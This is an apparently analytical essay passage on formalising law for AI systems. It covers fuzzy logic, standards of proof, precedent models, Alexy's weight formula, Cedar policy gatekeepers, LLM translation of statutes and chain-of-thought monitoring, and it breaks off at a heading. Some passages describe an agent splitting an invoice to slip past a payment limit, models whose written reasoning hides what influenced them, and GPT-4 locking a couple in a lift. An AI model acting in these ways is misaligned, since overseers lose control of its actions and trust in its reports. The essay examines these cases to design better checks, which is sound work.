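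Fuzzy logic does capture something about borderline words that ordinary logic misses. "If a drying road is slippery now, it will still be slippery in a minute" seems true at every moment, but applying it often enough leads to the conclusion that a dry road is slippery. This is a version of the *sorites paradox*. If each step is only 0.99 true and the values multiply, the argument supports "slippery" to degree 0.55 after an hour and only 0.09 after four hours. The minimum rule doesn't help, because the smallest value in the chain is still 0.99. Many fuzzy logics therefore have two kinds of "and", and the encoder has to choose between them.

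A degree can also depend on what the norm is for. da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Fuzzy Logic and Formal Argumentation for Legal Interpretation*, examine an Italian statute of 2004 that allowed medically assisted reproduction only in cases of sterility or infertility. They ask whether it could cover couples who are able to conceive but likely to pass on a serious genetic disease. If the purpose was to stop parents from choosing their children's characteristics, they suggest a strict measure, which in its simplest form is:

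sterility = 1 − 1/n

Here n is the number of ovulations it takes the couple to conceive. A couple that conceives at the first ovulation scores 0, and one that needs three scores 0.67 (the article gives 0.75, which doesn't follow from its formula). If the purpose was to help people pass on their genes, a severe hereditary disease could raise the first couple's score almost to 1.

The model can therefore accommodate Fuller's point that people use a rule's purpose to decide what its words cover. It also uses arguments and counterarguments to find the best-supported purpose, but people have to write them. In 2015 Italy's Constitutional Court ended the dispute by declaring the restriction unconstitutional, a result that no measure of sterility could have produced.

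Marek Sergot, who had helped to encode the British Nationality Act, and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon objected to using fuzzy logic in law. They found it hard to say what "0.342 true" means or where such figures come from, and they thought the rules for combining the figures were arbitrary. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues reply that the figures only need to rank cases, and that encoders can get them from agreement among people or from similarity to typical examples. They add that taking the minimum of the figures suits rankings because it never produces a new value, while multiplying them suits probabilities.

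These are reasonable replies, but they don't explain the threshold. If 0.6 means only "more slippery than a road at 0.5", then a threshold of 0.4 means nothing until someone identifies a road that scores 0.4 and explains why the duty should start there. Some legal terms don't have a single scale. *Marry Me a Little*, an essay on precision in law, points out that people who disagree about whether the death penalty is cruel may be unsure which properties make a punishment cruel. Giving the death penalty a score of 0.6 for "cruel" would hide that disagreement.

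### Degrees of belief

A probability of 0.6 that the road is wet describes what someone knows about the road, which may be completely wet or completely dry. A road that is wet to degree 0.6 is partly wet, even if everyone knows exactly where the water is.

The difference matters when the car has to stop. Suppose a car doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, and that a partly wet road gives it a grip in between. An obstacle is 45 m ahead:

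```
dry road:                20² / (2 × 8)      =  25 m
wet road:                20² / (2 × 4)      =  50 m
wet to degree 0.6:       20² / (2 × 5.6)    ≈  36 m
average, if the chance
   of a wet road is 0.6: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 =  40 m
```

On the partly wet road the car needs about 36 m and stops in time. If there is instead a 0.6 chance that the road is wet, then in six cases out of ten the car needs 50 m and hits the obstacle. The average stopping distance of 40 m looks safe only because it combines the wet and dry cases, and the car would not stop in that distance in either one.

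Probabilities also combine differently from degrees. If there is a 0.6 chance that the road is slippery and a 0.5 chance that the traffic is dense, the chance of both could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and it is 0.3 if the two are independent. The fuzzy rules gave the same three numbers, but traffic records could show which probability is right. The chance that a road is both wet and not wet is always zero, whereas under the minimum rule a road that is wet to degree 0.6 is "wet and not wet" to degree 0.4, so a duty with a threshold of 0.4 could apply because of a contradiction.

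An object legal language could include both degrees of truth and probabilities if it labelled which was which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operator for "probably" that logicians have added to fuzzy logic. With this operator, the degree of truth of "probably, the road is wet" equals the probability that the road is wet.

Courts already decide cases on uncertain facts. In civil cases, English and American courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, which many lawyers read as a probability above 0.5. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and usually refuse to put a figure on it. Neither standard suits a car deciding whether to brake. If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times worse than stopping for no reason, the car should stop whenever the chance that the shape ahead is a pedestrian exceeds about one in a thousand. A court judging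 a collision afterwards can require much stronger evidence before it blames anyone.

A probability above 0.5 may not be enough to win a civil case. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that a randomly chosen spectator didn't pay is 0.501, but few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against that spectator. A court normally wants evidence about the particular person. An encoding that reduced the standard of proof to "p > 0.5" would leave out that requirement.

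### Comparing a case with earlier ones

When lawyers argue about a standard such as "safe speed", they compare the case with earlier ones and seldom measure anything. HYPO, a program from the 1980s for arguing about American trade secrets law, did this with *factors*, which are facts that favour one side. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) uses a case called Yokana as an example. The defendant had taken tools from the company that was suing, which favoured the company. But the company had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and others could have discovered them by examining the product. Both facts favoured the defendant, who won.

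In HYPO's three-step arguments, one side cites a precedent, the other distinguishes it or cites a counterexample, and the first replies. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), HYPO's successor, CATO, arranged the factors in a hierarchy to control these replies. A lawyer can say that one factor cancels another, or stands in for it, only if both fall under the same heading. CATO also doesn't generally treat the absence of a factor as a reason for the other side. Anyone encoding law needs to know this, because many programs treat a missing fact as false.

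The philosopher John Horty turned factors into an exact account of when a precedent binds a later court. In his *reason model*, as *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets it out, a precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the factors that the court gave as its reason. The decision shows that this reason outweighed everything on the other side. A later court must therefore reach the same outcome if two conditions hold:

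- The court's reason in the precedent is also present in the new case.
- Every factor for the losing side in the new case was also present in the precedent.

Three invented cases about driving in fog show how this works:

| | Factors for "unsafe speed" | Factors for "safe speed" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, already decided | Fog, worn tyres | No other traffic, injured passenger | Unsafe, because of the fog |
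| Case 2, new | Fog, children near the kerb | No other traffic | Precedent forces "unsafe" |
| Case 3, new | Fog, worn tyres | No other traffic, a driverless car that reacts in 0.3 seconds | Open |

In case 1 the court held that fog outweighed both an empty road and an injured passenger. Case 2 has the same fog and less to excuse the driver, so a court that called the speed safe would contradict the precedent. Case 3 has a new factor, quick reactions, which no court has compared with fog, so the court can decide either way. If it finds the speed safe because of the driver's quick reactions, it establishes that quick reactions outweigh fog and worn tyres together, and later courts must follow that decision too.

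The result in case 2 depends on the reason the court gave in case 1. Horty's stricter *result model* treats all the factors on the winning side as the reason, which would leave case 2 open because its driver has good tyres. An encoder who recorded only facts and verdicts could not use the reason model. Judges usually explain their decisions, and *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to extract the reasons they give for applying a vague term such as "dwelling" to a particular place.

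Real precedents also contradict one another. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) extend Horty's result model to deal with this. In an example from the 2025 paper, a plaintiff loses even though her case is stronger than one an earlier plaintiff won. A third case may then resemble both, so that one precedent requires a win and the other a loss. The model resolves such conflicts as lawyers do, using the date of each decision and the ranking of the courts. Encoders would need to store these details with every case.

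For standards, this method has a big advantage over fuzzy logic and probability. If the precedents settle a case, the program can show which precedent applies and why. Otherwise it returns "open" instead of a number in the middle. But the factors are all or nothing. Somebody has to decide how thick the mist must be to count as "fog", and the program then treats fog that cuts visibility to 50 m the same as fog that cuts it to 200 m, even though the thicker fog is a much stronger reason to slow down.

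*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) raises the deeper objection that nobody can break a term such as "reasonable" down into well-defined factors, because legislators chose it to let judges consider whatever matters in each case. The paper is right that nobody can list every factor, but Horty's model doesn't need a complete list. If a new case includes a factor that no court has considered, and that factor favours the side that lost before, the court can decide either way. The model will still be of little use for driverless cars until courts have decided a fair number of cases about them.

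### Weighing with numbers

A court that decides an open case has to weigh the reasons itself. Lawsky's ranked tax rules don't help, because their order is the same in every case, while the importance of getting a passenger to hospital varies with the injury. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Alexy (2003) tries to give such weighing an exact form, which he developed for constitutional courts because they often have to decide whether a law restricts a right too much.

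Alexy grades an interference with a right as light, moderate or serious. He illustrates this with a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him DM 12,000, which the Federal Constitutional Court regarded as a serious interference with free expression. The Constitutional Court considered "born murderer" at most a moderate interference with the officer's rights, because the magazine had given many people similar joke labels. It therefore found damages for that phrase disproportionate. It upheld the damages for "cripple", which it considered a serious attack on him.

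Alexy assigns 1 to light, 2 to moderate and 4 to serious. He then adds two more quantities, the general importance of each principle on the same scale, and the reliability of the factual claims on each side, which is 1 for certain, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false. His *weight formula* is:

W = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The top line describes the right that a measure restricts, and the bottom line describes the aim that the measure serves. I is the seriousness of the interference in the top line, and the seriousness of the harm if the authorities do nothing in the bottom line. The W inside the fraction is general importance, and R is reliability. If the result is above 1, the restriction goes too far.

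Suppose a city wants delivery robots to store video of everyone they pass, so that investigators can reconstruct collisions. Without the video, the harm to safety would be serious, but the evidence for this is only plausible. The interference with privacy is moderate and certain. The two principles are equally important in general:

```
safety:    4 × 2 × ½  =  4
privacy:   2 × 2 × 1  =  4
```

The result is a tie, which Alexy calls a stalemate. The formula doesn't determine an answer, so the legislature has discretion. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that an interference is disproportionate only if it outweighs the benefit, so a court would let the city's rule stand. It would also have let the city decide against recording. A robot's software doesn't have this discretion, so the decision has to go back to the council.

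The tie also depends on the numbers Alexy gave to the grades. If "serious" counts as 3 instead of 4, safety scores 3 × 2 × ½ = 3 and privacy still scores 4. The city is then not allowed to require the recordings, even though nobody has changed their mind about how serious anything is. Petersen makes this objection in general terms in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*. Multiplication only makes sense if "serious" is a definite number of times worse than "moderate". People can at best rank constitutional values, so an arbitrary choice of scale may decide the case.

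Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, replies that ranking is enough, because a court needs to know only which side weighs more, and that Alexy uses numbers just to illustrate judgements reached in other ways. Ranking is enough in the *Titanic* case, where the two interferences differ only in seriousness, so any rising scale gives the same winner. It isn't enough for the robots' video, where safety is ahead on seriousness but behind on reliability, so the result depends on the size of each difference. Borowski thinks that a three-grade scale is nearly as easy to justify as a ranking and still permits the arithmetic, but the scales 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4 both have three grades and give different results.

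Alexy's reason for doubling at each step is that rights resist restriction more and more strongly as the restriction becomes more severe. He divides each grade into three to make a nine-grade scale and imagines a life sentence for dropping a cigar stub. With doubling, freedom outweighs the reason for the sentence by 256 to 1. That ratio seems to reflect the absurdity of the sentence fairly, but the case for doubling is a moral argument about rights, and a legislature that disagreed with it would need a different scale.

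Alexy also doubts that people can use much finer grades. They can understand "moderately serious", but a third level of division would produce phrases such as "seriously slightly moderate", which nobody could justify to a court. If Alexy is right, the scale of degrees that Baturin wants would have to be quite short wherever lawyers have to defend the grades.

The formula may be more useful for checking a decision than for making one. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the German ban on cannabis although it found the evidence for the ban only "maintainable", which Alexy scores as ½. The ban's effect on liberty was certain, so its score is not reduced. Even if the threat to public health was serious, which scores 4, the benefits of the ban could score no more than 4 × ½ = 2. The court must therefore have thought that the interference with liberty was moderate at most, and people who consider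 a criminal ban a serious interference know which step to challenge. Alexy says that the real premises of the formula are judgements rather than numbers.

### From a degree to an action

Critics often complain that this arithmetic makes a choice look like a measurement. Someone who reads that a road is slippery to degree 0.6 may not realise that an engineer made up the figure. But people who apply standards without numbers also make choices, and these can be even harder to see. For example, a police officer who ignores the first 5 mph above the limit may never tell anyone. A threshold in a published file is easier to challenge, as long as the file also records who chose it and why.

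Thresholds also bring back the sharp line that degrees were meant to remove. If a duty starts at 0.4, it doesn't apply to a car on a road at 0.39, though no one could tell that road from one at 0.41. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues accept that judges must eventually say yes or no. They compare law with industrial control, where a fuzzy system also ends with one exact setting, and argue that the program should keep track of the imprecision until the final decision.

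The comparison works best when the action itself comes in degrees. A car could reduce its speed gradually as the road gets more slippery:

speed = 80 − 40 × slipperiness

It would drive at 60 km/h on a road rated 0.5 and at 59.6 km/h on one rated 0.51, so a small change in the rating changes the speed only slightly. Some legal outcomes are graded too. For example, courts in many countries reduce an injured person's damages by a percentage if she was partly to blame. But other decisions are all or nothing, such as whether a court convicts a driver or whether a robot enters a closed street.

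A degree also doesn't give the reasons for a judgement. A driver told only that her speed was "unsafe to degree 0.7" has no reasoning to dispute, but if she is told that fog outweighed the empty road, she can reply that the fog had cleared. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes using formally verified law to train legal AI, accepts that an argument about an open-textured term may be impossible to prove or disprove, and that there may be no single correct way to formalise it. A program can still check the argument's structure, including whether it deals with every required factor in the right order and whether each deductive step is valid. Baturin hoped for more, but this check would catch a system that had ignored the injured passenger.

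### Sending unsettled cases to a person

Encoders could avoid much of this by recording only whether a question is settled. Endicott (1997) argues that vague language leaves some, but not all, of the law's requirements indeterminate. If so, software could apply the settled requirements and refer the rest to a person. Encoders would have to mark whether each norm is settled for each type of situation, because even a vague norm like "drive at a safe speed" clearly forbids driving at 140 km/h in thick fog.

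*XAI-LAW* (2026), a logic programming tool for criminal cases, has a feature that would help with this and is probably the closest existing match for Baturin's "range of meanings". The difference between robbery and snatch theft can depend on how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body, which nobody can measure objectively. The program produces a separate answer for each possible level of attachment instead of picking a number. New evidence, such as a photograph showing a gap between a handbag and the victim's waist, rules out some levels. If all the remaining levels lead to the same offence, nobody has to choose between them.

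The same idea works for the driverless car in fog, where no court has decided whether the limit is about 75 km/h, using the car's own reaction time, or 58 km/h, using a human's:

| Speed | With the car's reaction time | With a human's reaction time | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 km/h | Lawful | Lawful | Settled |
| 70 km/h | Lawful | Unlawful | Unsettled |
| 80 km/h | Unlawful | Unlawful | Settled |

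The car can drive at 55 km/h, which is lawful on both readings, without stopping to ask for help. Its manufacturer can meanwhile ask the regulator whether 70 is lawful. Prakken similarly suggests that designers keep a car's behaviour safely within a vague term's meaning. The method needs no degrees, thresholds or weights, though somebody has to list the acceptable readings.

An AI system can't always choose an action that is lawful on every reading of the law, because sometimes there isn't one. For example, a car that slows down enough to satisfy the strictest view of safety may be illegally impeding the traffic behind it. Asking a person is unlikely to help, since a remote operator with two seconds to answer can hardly weigh the reasons properly. The designers need a fallback for such cases, and someone with legal authority should approve it before the car goes on the road.

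Referral to a person works better for slower decisions. *Metis AI* (2026), which tries to identify tasks that AI systems handle badly, gives the example of judging whether a project has made the "reasonable progress" that a grant requires. This decision is not urgent, and nothing irreversible happens while a person considers it. Similarly, a benefits office could have software check income and dates while an official decides whether terms such as "undue hardship" apply.

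The marks can also be wrong. An encoder would probably have marked "no vehicles in the park" as settled for army trucks and never thought of the memorial. A manufacturer may prefer to mark a question as settled because referrals cost money. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) attempts to measure ambiguity in rules, and an independent measure might reveal some of the wrong marks. The people affected should still be able to contest a decision that the software treated as settled, and encoders should review the marks after each relevant judgment.

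An AI system also has to refer a question to someone with the power to answer it. A remote operator can tell a waiting car whether a barrier means the road is closed, but only a court, regulator or legislature can decide whose reaction time counts in fog. Until one does, the car should keep to 55.

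## Do language models make a special legal language unnecessary?

Baturin assumed that a machine can follow the law only if somebody first reduces it to a formal language. Language models, which learn from very large collections of text, have weakened that assumption because they can answer questions about a statute written in ordinary prose. Companies also use them to build *agents*, systems that can take actions such as sending emails or making payments. An agent that can work from the statute itself seems to have little need for an object legal language.

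Suppose a company has an agent that buys its supplies, and wants it to follow three norms:

a. It must not make a payment above £500 without a manager's approval.

b. It must pay every valid invoice within 30 days.

c. It must not mislead suppliers.

The company could put these sentences in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. It could install a separate program that checks each action against formal rules before the action takes effect. Or it could have a language model translate the sentences into formal rules, and ask a lawyer to approve the translation before any software applies it.

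### Law in ordinary prose

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, compares programming languages, plain language and legal language as ways for people to tell an AI system what they want. He considers how consistently readers interpret each one and how much background knowledge they bring to it. Computers interpret code consistently but with almost no background knowledge, while readers of plain language have plenty of background knowledge but interpret it less consistently. Nay thinks legal language offers the best balance, because courts have spent a long time working out what its terms require.

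His example is an automated financial adviser. A client tells it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks with her savings. Its designers change the goal to a high probability of a comfortable sum, and the next client retires rich on paper, but with investments she can't sell without destroying their value. Nay suggests adding that the system should serve as the client's *fiduciary*, someone legally required to act in another person's interests, such as a trustee or lawyer. Those few words would refer the system to all the cases in which courts have judged fiduciaries.

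Nay's view is nearly the opposite of Baturin's. Baturin wants a stricter language because people's goals are vague, while Nay wants a vague standard because nobody can list what should happen in every situation. In *Law Informs Code* (2023), Nay compares the problem to a contract, whose parties can't foresee every "if-then" contingency. He also thinks AI reverses the usual trade-off between rules and standards. People can write a standard easily but find it hard to apply, whereas he argues that a standard is hard for a model to learn but then easy to apply to new situations.

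Nay tested several models on questions about fiduciary duty that he constructed from US court opinions. A model from 2020 scored 27%, which was worse than guessing, and OpenAI's latest model in January 2023 scored 78%. The trend supports his prediction that better models would understand legal standards better. But a model that can recognise a breach in a court opinion may not be able to avoid one while managing someone's money.

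Fiduciary duty also leaves out most of the people an agent can harm. Nay imagines the adviser causing a plane crash after betting that the airline's shares will fall. The adviser owes its fiduciary duty to the client, so other laws have to protect the passengers. Nay's claim that a model needs no court to settle the meaning of a standard it has learned is also too strong. Existing judgments about safe speeds may not settle whose reaction time counts when a driverless car is in fog, even if a model has learned from all of them.

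### Legal alignment

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys a broader programme for building law into AI systems. Developers could make a system obey the legal rules that would apply to a person doing the same thing. For example, an agent building a website would check the licence before copying a photograph. Developers could also teach the system legal methods of interpretation, or borrow legal structures, such as the rules on when an employee must ask an employer for clarification.

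Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call AI systems with a built-in commitment to obeying the law *law-following AI*. An early definition by O'Keefe, which Nay quotes, requires these systems to comply rigorously with a defined set of human rules, interpreted by legal methods. At present the law places duties on the people and companies behind an AI agent. In 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues also considered changing the law to impose duties on AI systems themselves. Kolt and colleagues note that this might require the law to treat the systems as legal actors, as it does companies.

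Telling the purchasing agent to "obey the law" leaves a lot undecided. If its supplier is in Germany and its servers are in Ireland, somebody has to decide which country's law it should follow. They also have to choose a method of interpretation and say how certain compliance must be. Norm c is even harder to apply, because fraud usually requires intent, and lawyers don't agree on how to apply intent to software. Kolt and colleagues list many of these choices and do not claim that prose removes them.

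They treat legal compliance as a minimum for safe AI. Law does not address many moral questions, and some laws are so unjust that a system should not carry them out. Like Hartzog, they think perfect compliance could be harmful where people have always expected exceptions. Baturin's proposal has the same difficulty, because he at first preferred not to let a system break norms.

### The rule documents that companies publish

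Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own. These prose documents are probably the closest thing in use to Baturin's "normative block", but they work differently.

Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, used the document during training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A model answers a request that might lead to harm. A copy of the model criticises the answer in light of one randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the revisions. In a second phase, a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and those choices guide further training.

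A trained language model has no separate set of norms that a lawyer could read and amend. Some systems can consult written rules while they work, but they have to interpret the prose each time. In an object legal language, lawyers and engineers would fix the meaning of each symbol in advance.

The documents do deal with some of the same problems. OpenAI's document has a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by their source, so a user can't cancel a rule set by the company. An object legal language would need something similar to stop a thief from giving a robot new goals. Kolt and colleagues observe that Claude's original constitution gave little guidance on what to do when its principles conflicted, and that the 2026 version is meant to correct this. The original took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. OpenAI's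 document requires its models to follow applicable law.

A legislature can settle a dispute about what its statute should mean, and a court can settle what it does mean. An AI company writes its model's rules, trains the model to interpret them and judges the result itself. Kolt and colleagues see this combination of roles as a reason to use more law. Baturin would also see it as a reason to involve outside lawyers, though lawyers employed by the company would not solve the problem.

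### Five models, one rule

A conversation with GPT-4 shows what can happen when a model interprets broad rules by itself. Researchers told it to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and GPT-4 responded by locking them in the lift for their own safety. When the researchers said that some time had passed, it let the couple out because keeping them there might do more harm than good.

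He and colleagues then measured how often models disagree about a rule. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's original constitution and took real conversations between people and a chatbot. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judged whether the chatbot's replies complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

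One dissenter is enough to break unanimity, so these percentages overstate the conflict. The main measure in the experiment is *entropy*, which also reflects how evenly the votes split:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of votes for each answer. With five votes on a yes-or-no question, the possible values are:

```
5 to 0:   0
4 to 1:   0.72
3 to 2:   0.97
```

The researchers tried to reduce the disagreement on five of the most disputed rules by telling every model to interpret them using the same method. They tested twelve methods based on ones lawyers use, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. Most reduced the disagreement, but a method that helped with one rule could have little effect on another. Without instructions, all five models tended to read the rules broadly.

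Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. A language model proposed new wordings for another five rules, and a single judge model evaluated them under each of the twelve methods. Three of the changes were, in shortened form:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Average entropy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
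| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other listed rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |

Seven people checked whether the revisions changed the rules' meaning, and in these cases most saw no substantial change. A lawyer probably would see one, because the original rule was a duty to do something and the new version is a prohibition. A reply with a pancake recipe doesn't discourage torture, so on a literal reading it breaks the original rule, but it complies with the new one.

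This suggests that some of the disagreement came from the form of the rules rather than from deep moral ambiguity. The original rule has no "if" clause limiting it to conversations about torture. He et al. note that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for deciding whether a rule applies. A formal language would have made the drafter write a condition or leave a visible blank.

Models can also agree and be wrong. A rule that every reply obviously breaks would have an entropy of zero, because the models would all agree that it was broken. He and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee the interpretation that the rule's author intended. Stronger models might agree more often than these five, but they can't recover a condition that the author never considered.

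### A gatekeeper with formal rules

The company could instead put a program between the agent and the bank. It could write the program's rules in Cedar, a policy language that Amazon released as open source in 2023. Amazon originally designed Cedar to control what people could open or change in an application, and since late 2025 has also offered it for controlling agents. When the agent tries to use a tool, software outside the model checks the request against the policies and allows or refuses it.

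Norm a might look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"buyer", action == Action::"pay", resource);

forbid (principal == Agent::"buyer", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when   { context.amount > 500 }
unless { context.manager_approved };
```

The first policy lets the agent make payments. The second blocks a payment above £500 unless a manager has approved it. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" that applies always overrides a "permit". The agent's reasons for wanting to pay £600 can't affect the decision. Because the language is small, analysis tools can also prove that no payment above the limit will be allowed without approval.

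Exceptions are awkward to write because "forbid" always takes priority. Unlike in Lawsky's tax rules, the encoder can't rank a new exception above an old prohibition and has to add another "unless" to the prohibition instead.

Cedar can't express norm b because it only evaluates requests. An agent that forgets an invoice makes no request, so there is nothing to refuse. In deontic notation, Cedar can forbid payment, F(pay), or permit it, P(pay), but can't require it, O(pay). It therefore can't state a duty with a deadline, or a duty to pay interest if the deadline passes. Many of the norms people most want machines to follow are duties to act, such as stopping after a collision or warning a customer about a danger.

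A policy for norm c could stop the agent from emailing suppliers altogether, but Cedar cannot judge whether an email is misleading. Another program would have to make that judgement and pass Cedar a yes or no, and if that program is a language model, the problem of interpretation returns.

Even norm a needs care, because the agent could pay a £900 invoice in two parts of £450. Cedar would allow both, since it checks each request separately. To prevent this, the payment system would have to supply a running total for each invoice. The record of the manager's approval must also come from somewhere the agent can't write to, or the check would rely on the agent's own claim that the manager approved.

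### Translating law into formal rules

Richer languages such as L4 can state norm b, but encoding law by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, report anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder encodes only four or five pages a day. They tried to speed this up by having language models translate the complaint-handling rules in Australia's telecommunications consumer code into defeasible deontic logic.

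DeepSeek R1 first divided the code into short passages. The researchers then tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and R1, on the translation, giving them step-by-step instructions and up to three worked examples. They also trained GPT-4o on a small set of examples, and tried using one model to pick out the basic terms and another to write the rules.

One translation dealt with when a company may close a complaint. In simplified form, it was:

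```
complaint, consumer consents            ⇒  P(close)
complaint, company followed clause (c)  ⇒  P(close)
complaint, company followed clause (d)  ⇒  P(close)
complaint, company followed clause (e)  ⇒  P(close)
```

Each line is plausible, but the general rule is missing:

```
complaint  ⇒  O(not close)
```

Software running the first version would never stop a company from closing a complaint, because that version contains four exceptions but no prohibition for them to override. Someone checking it line by line could easily miss the omission, since each line is correct on its own.

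Horner and colleagues asked whether each translation was complete, then put five further questions about each rule, covering its syntax, its meaning, the deontic operator, the conditions and the names of the terms. A translation's score is:

score = m × (average share of the five checks that its rules pass)

Here m is 1 if the translation is complete and ½ if it is not. If the four permissions passed every check, the translation above would score ½, which seems high for one that omits the main duty. A stricter measure, which counts only perfect translations, would give it 0.

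The models also wrote "and" where the code meant "or", and added conditions that were unnecessary or had no basis in the text. With an early version of the instructions, they turned a permission to close a complaint into an obligation, an error that later versions avoided. Horner and colleagues describe the match with expert encodings as promising. The models sometimes translated the same passage differently even on settings meant to prevent this, so a lawyer would have to approve a particular output and keep it.

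According to *Closing the Loop*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger used GPT-4.1 to translate French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. This means the code followed Catala's grammar, but it could still get the law wrong, for example by taxing everyone at the wrong rate.

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes an experiment on insurance contracts that compared asking a model directly, having it write Prolog unaided, and having it write Prolog with expert guidance. With expert guidance, GPT-4o and o1 scored 100%, but the contract was simplified and the guidance drew on questions and answers that people had already validated. The result shows that models can write correct legal code when experts have done much of the interpretation.

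Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn the EU's data protection regulation into trees of conditions and exceptions, with other agents and people checking the results. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) reports that most failures came from choices about abstraction rather than from faulty logic. Human coders had the same trouble when deciding whether "the robot blocks the kerb" was one term or two. Models may therefore be faster than people but not much better at choosing abstractions, the part people find hardest.

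Logic still causes some errors. In the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (NLL2FR, 2025), Steffes and Sasdelli identify negated conditionals as a challenge for models. A sentence such as "it is not the case that if a supplier is on our list, its invoice is valid" shows why they are tricky. In classical logic, its literal translation is:

¬(listed → valid) = listed ∧ ¬valid

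This statement means that the supplier is on the list and its invoice is invalid, but the writer meant only that being on the list doesn't guarantee a valid invoice.

### Translating the facts

Approved rules can only be applied to facts in the right form, and a model may have to supply those facts each time. In a paper in the same proceedings, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh tested how well GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite recognise factors of the kind that HYPO used. They used eight factors about trade secrets and eight about credit card applications. For each set, the models wrote a short case for each of the 254 combinations that included at least one factor but not all eight. The researchers then asked the models which factors each case contained.

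The models did best with concrete factors, especially ones that a contract establishes, and worst with complex factors that depended on context. Short descriptions also led to more errors. Models wrote the cases, so some apparent errors may be cases that lacked the intended factor. Even so, the pattern is discouraging for norm b, because whether an invoice is "valid" can depend on the contract, the delivery and an earlier email. Nobody will approve every such classification, even if a lawyer has approved the formal rule.

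### Approving a translation

A lawyer who has to approve hundreds of formulas may start to trust them, as the law students in the bankruptcy experiment trusted their partners' code. Specific cases are easier to judge than formulas. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* proposes comparing formal versions of a law by the decisions they encode, so two versions with quite different terms can be equivalent.

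Suppose two models translate norm b, and one starts the 30 days when the supplier sends the invoice while the other starts them when the company receives it. Software can search for a case in which the two versions disagree, such as an invoice that spent four days in the post and that the company paid 32 days after the supplier sent it. The lawyer then has to decide whether the company paid that one invoice on time, which is much easier than inspecting two sets of formulas. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Vernie and Grabmair used this kind of search on models' translations of EU provisions, and that experts reviewed the disagreements.

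The method finds only the points on which the versions differ, and two models that learned from similar text may leave out the same prohibition. An independent record is a better check where one exists. For example, researchers compared their Catala version of French family benefits with the official simulator and found a rule that another program, OpenFisca, had omitted. A new statute may have no such record until people have applied it for a while.

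### Can a system's account of its goals be trusted?

Baturin wanted an AI system to state its goals so that a lawyer could object before it acted. Many language models write out a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, which seems to suit this purpose. Kolt and colleagues (2026) think monitoring these steps could be useful, but conclude that such methods are often unreliable and do not adequately describe the reasons for a model's output.

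Researchers at Anthropic showed the problem in 2025. They added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a hint had evidently changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning reached the answer some other way, so a reader would have had no sign that the hint mattered.

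A chain of thought can still be useful evidence. Researchers at OpenAI reported in December 2025 that monitors generally caught more misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. If the purchasing agent writes that it will split an invoice to avoid the limit, the company should investigate. But the absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the agent had no such plan.

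An object legal language would make the agent's report more precise, but not more truthful. "Goal: pay invoice 310" is easier to check than a paragraph of explanation, but it could be just as misleading about why the agent chose that invoice. The company can partly avoid this problem by making the report binding. The agent would declare its plan in the formal language, and the gatekeeper would refuse any payment outside that plan. A lawyer could then rely on the declaration as a limit on what the agent can do, even if it misrepresented the agent's goals. But the declaration would not reveal a harmful purpose behind a series of permitted payments.

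### Precision, coverage and checking

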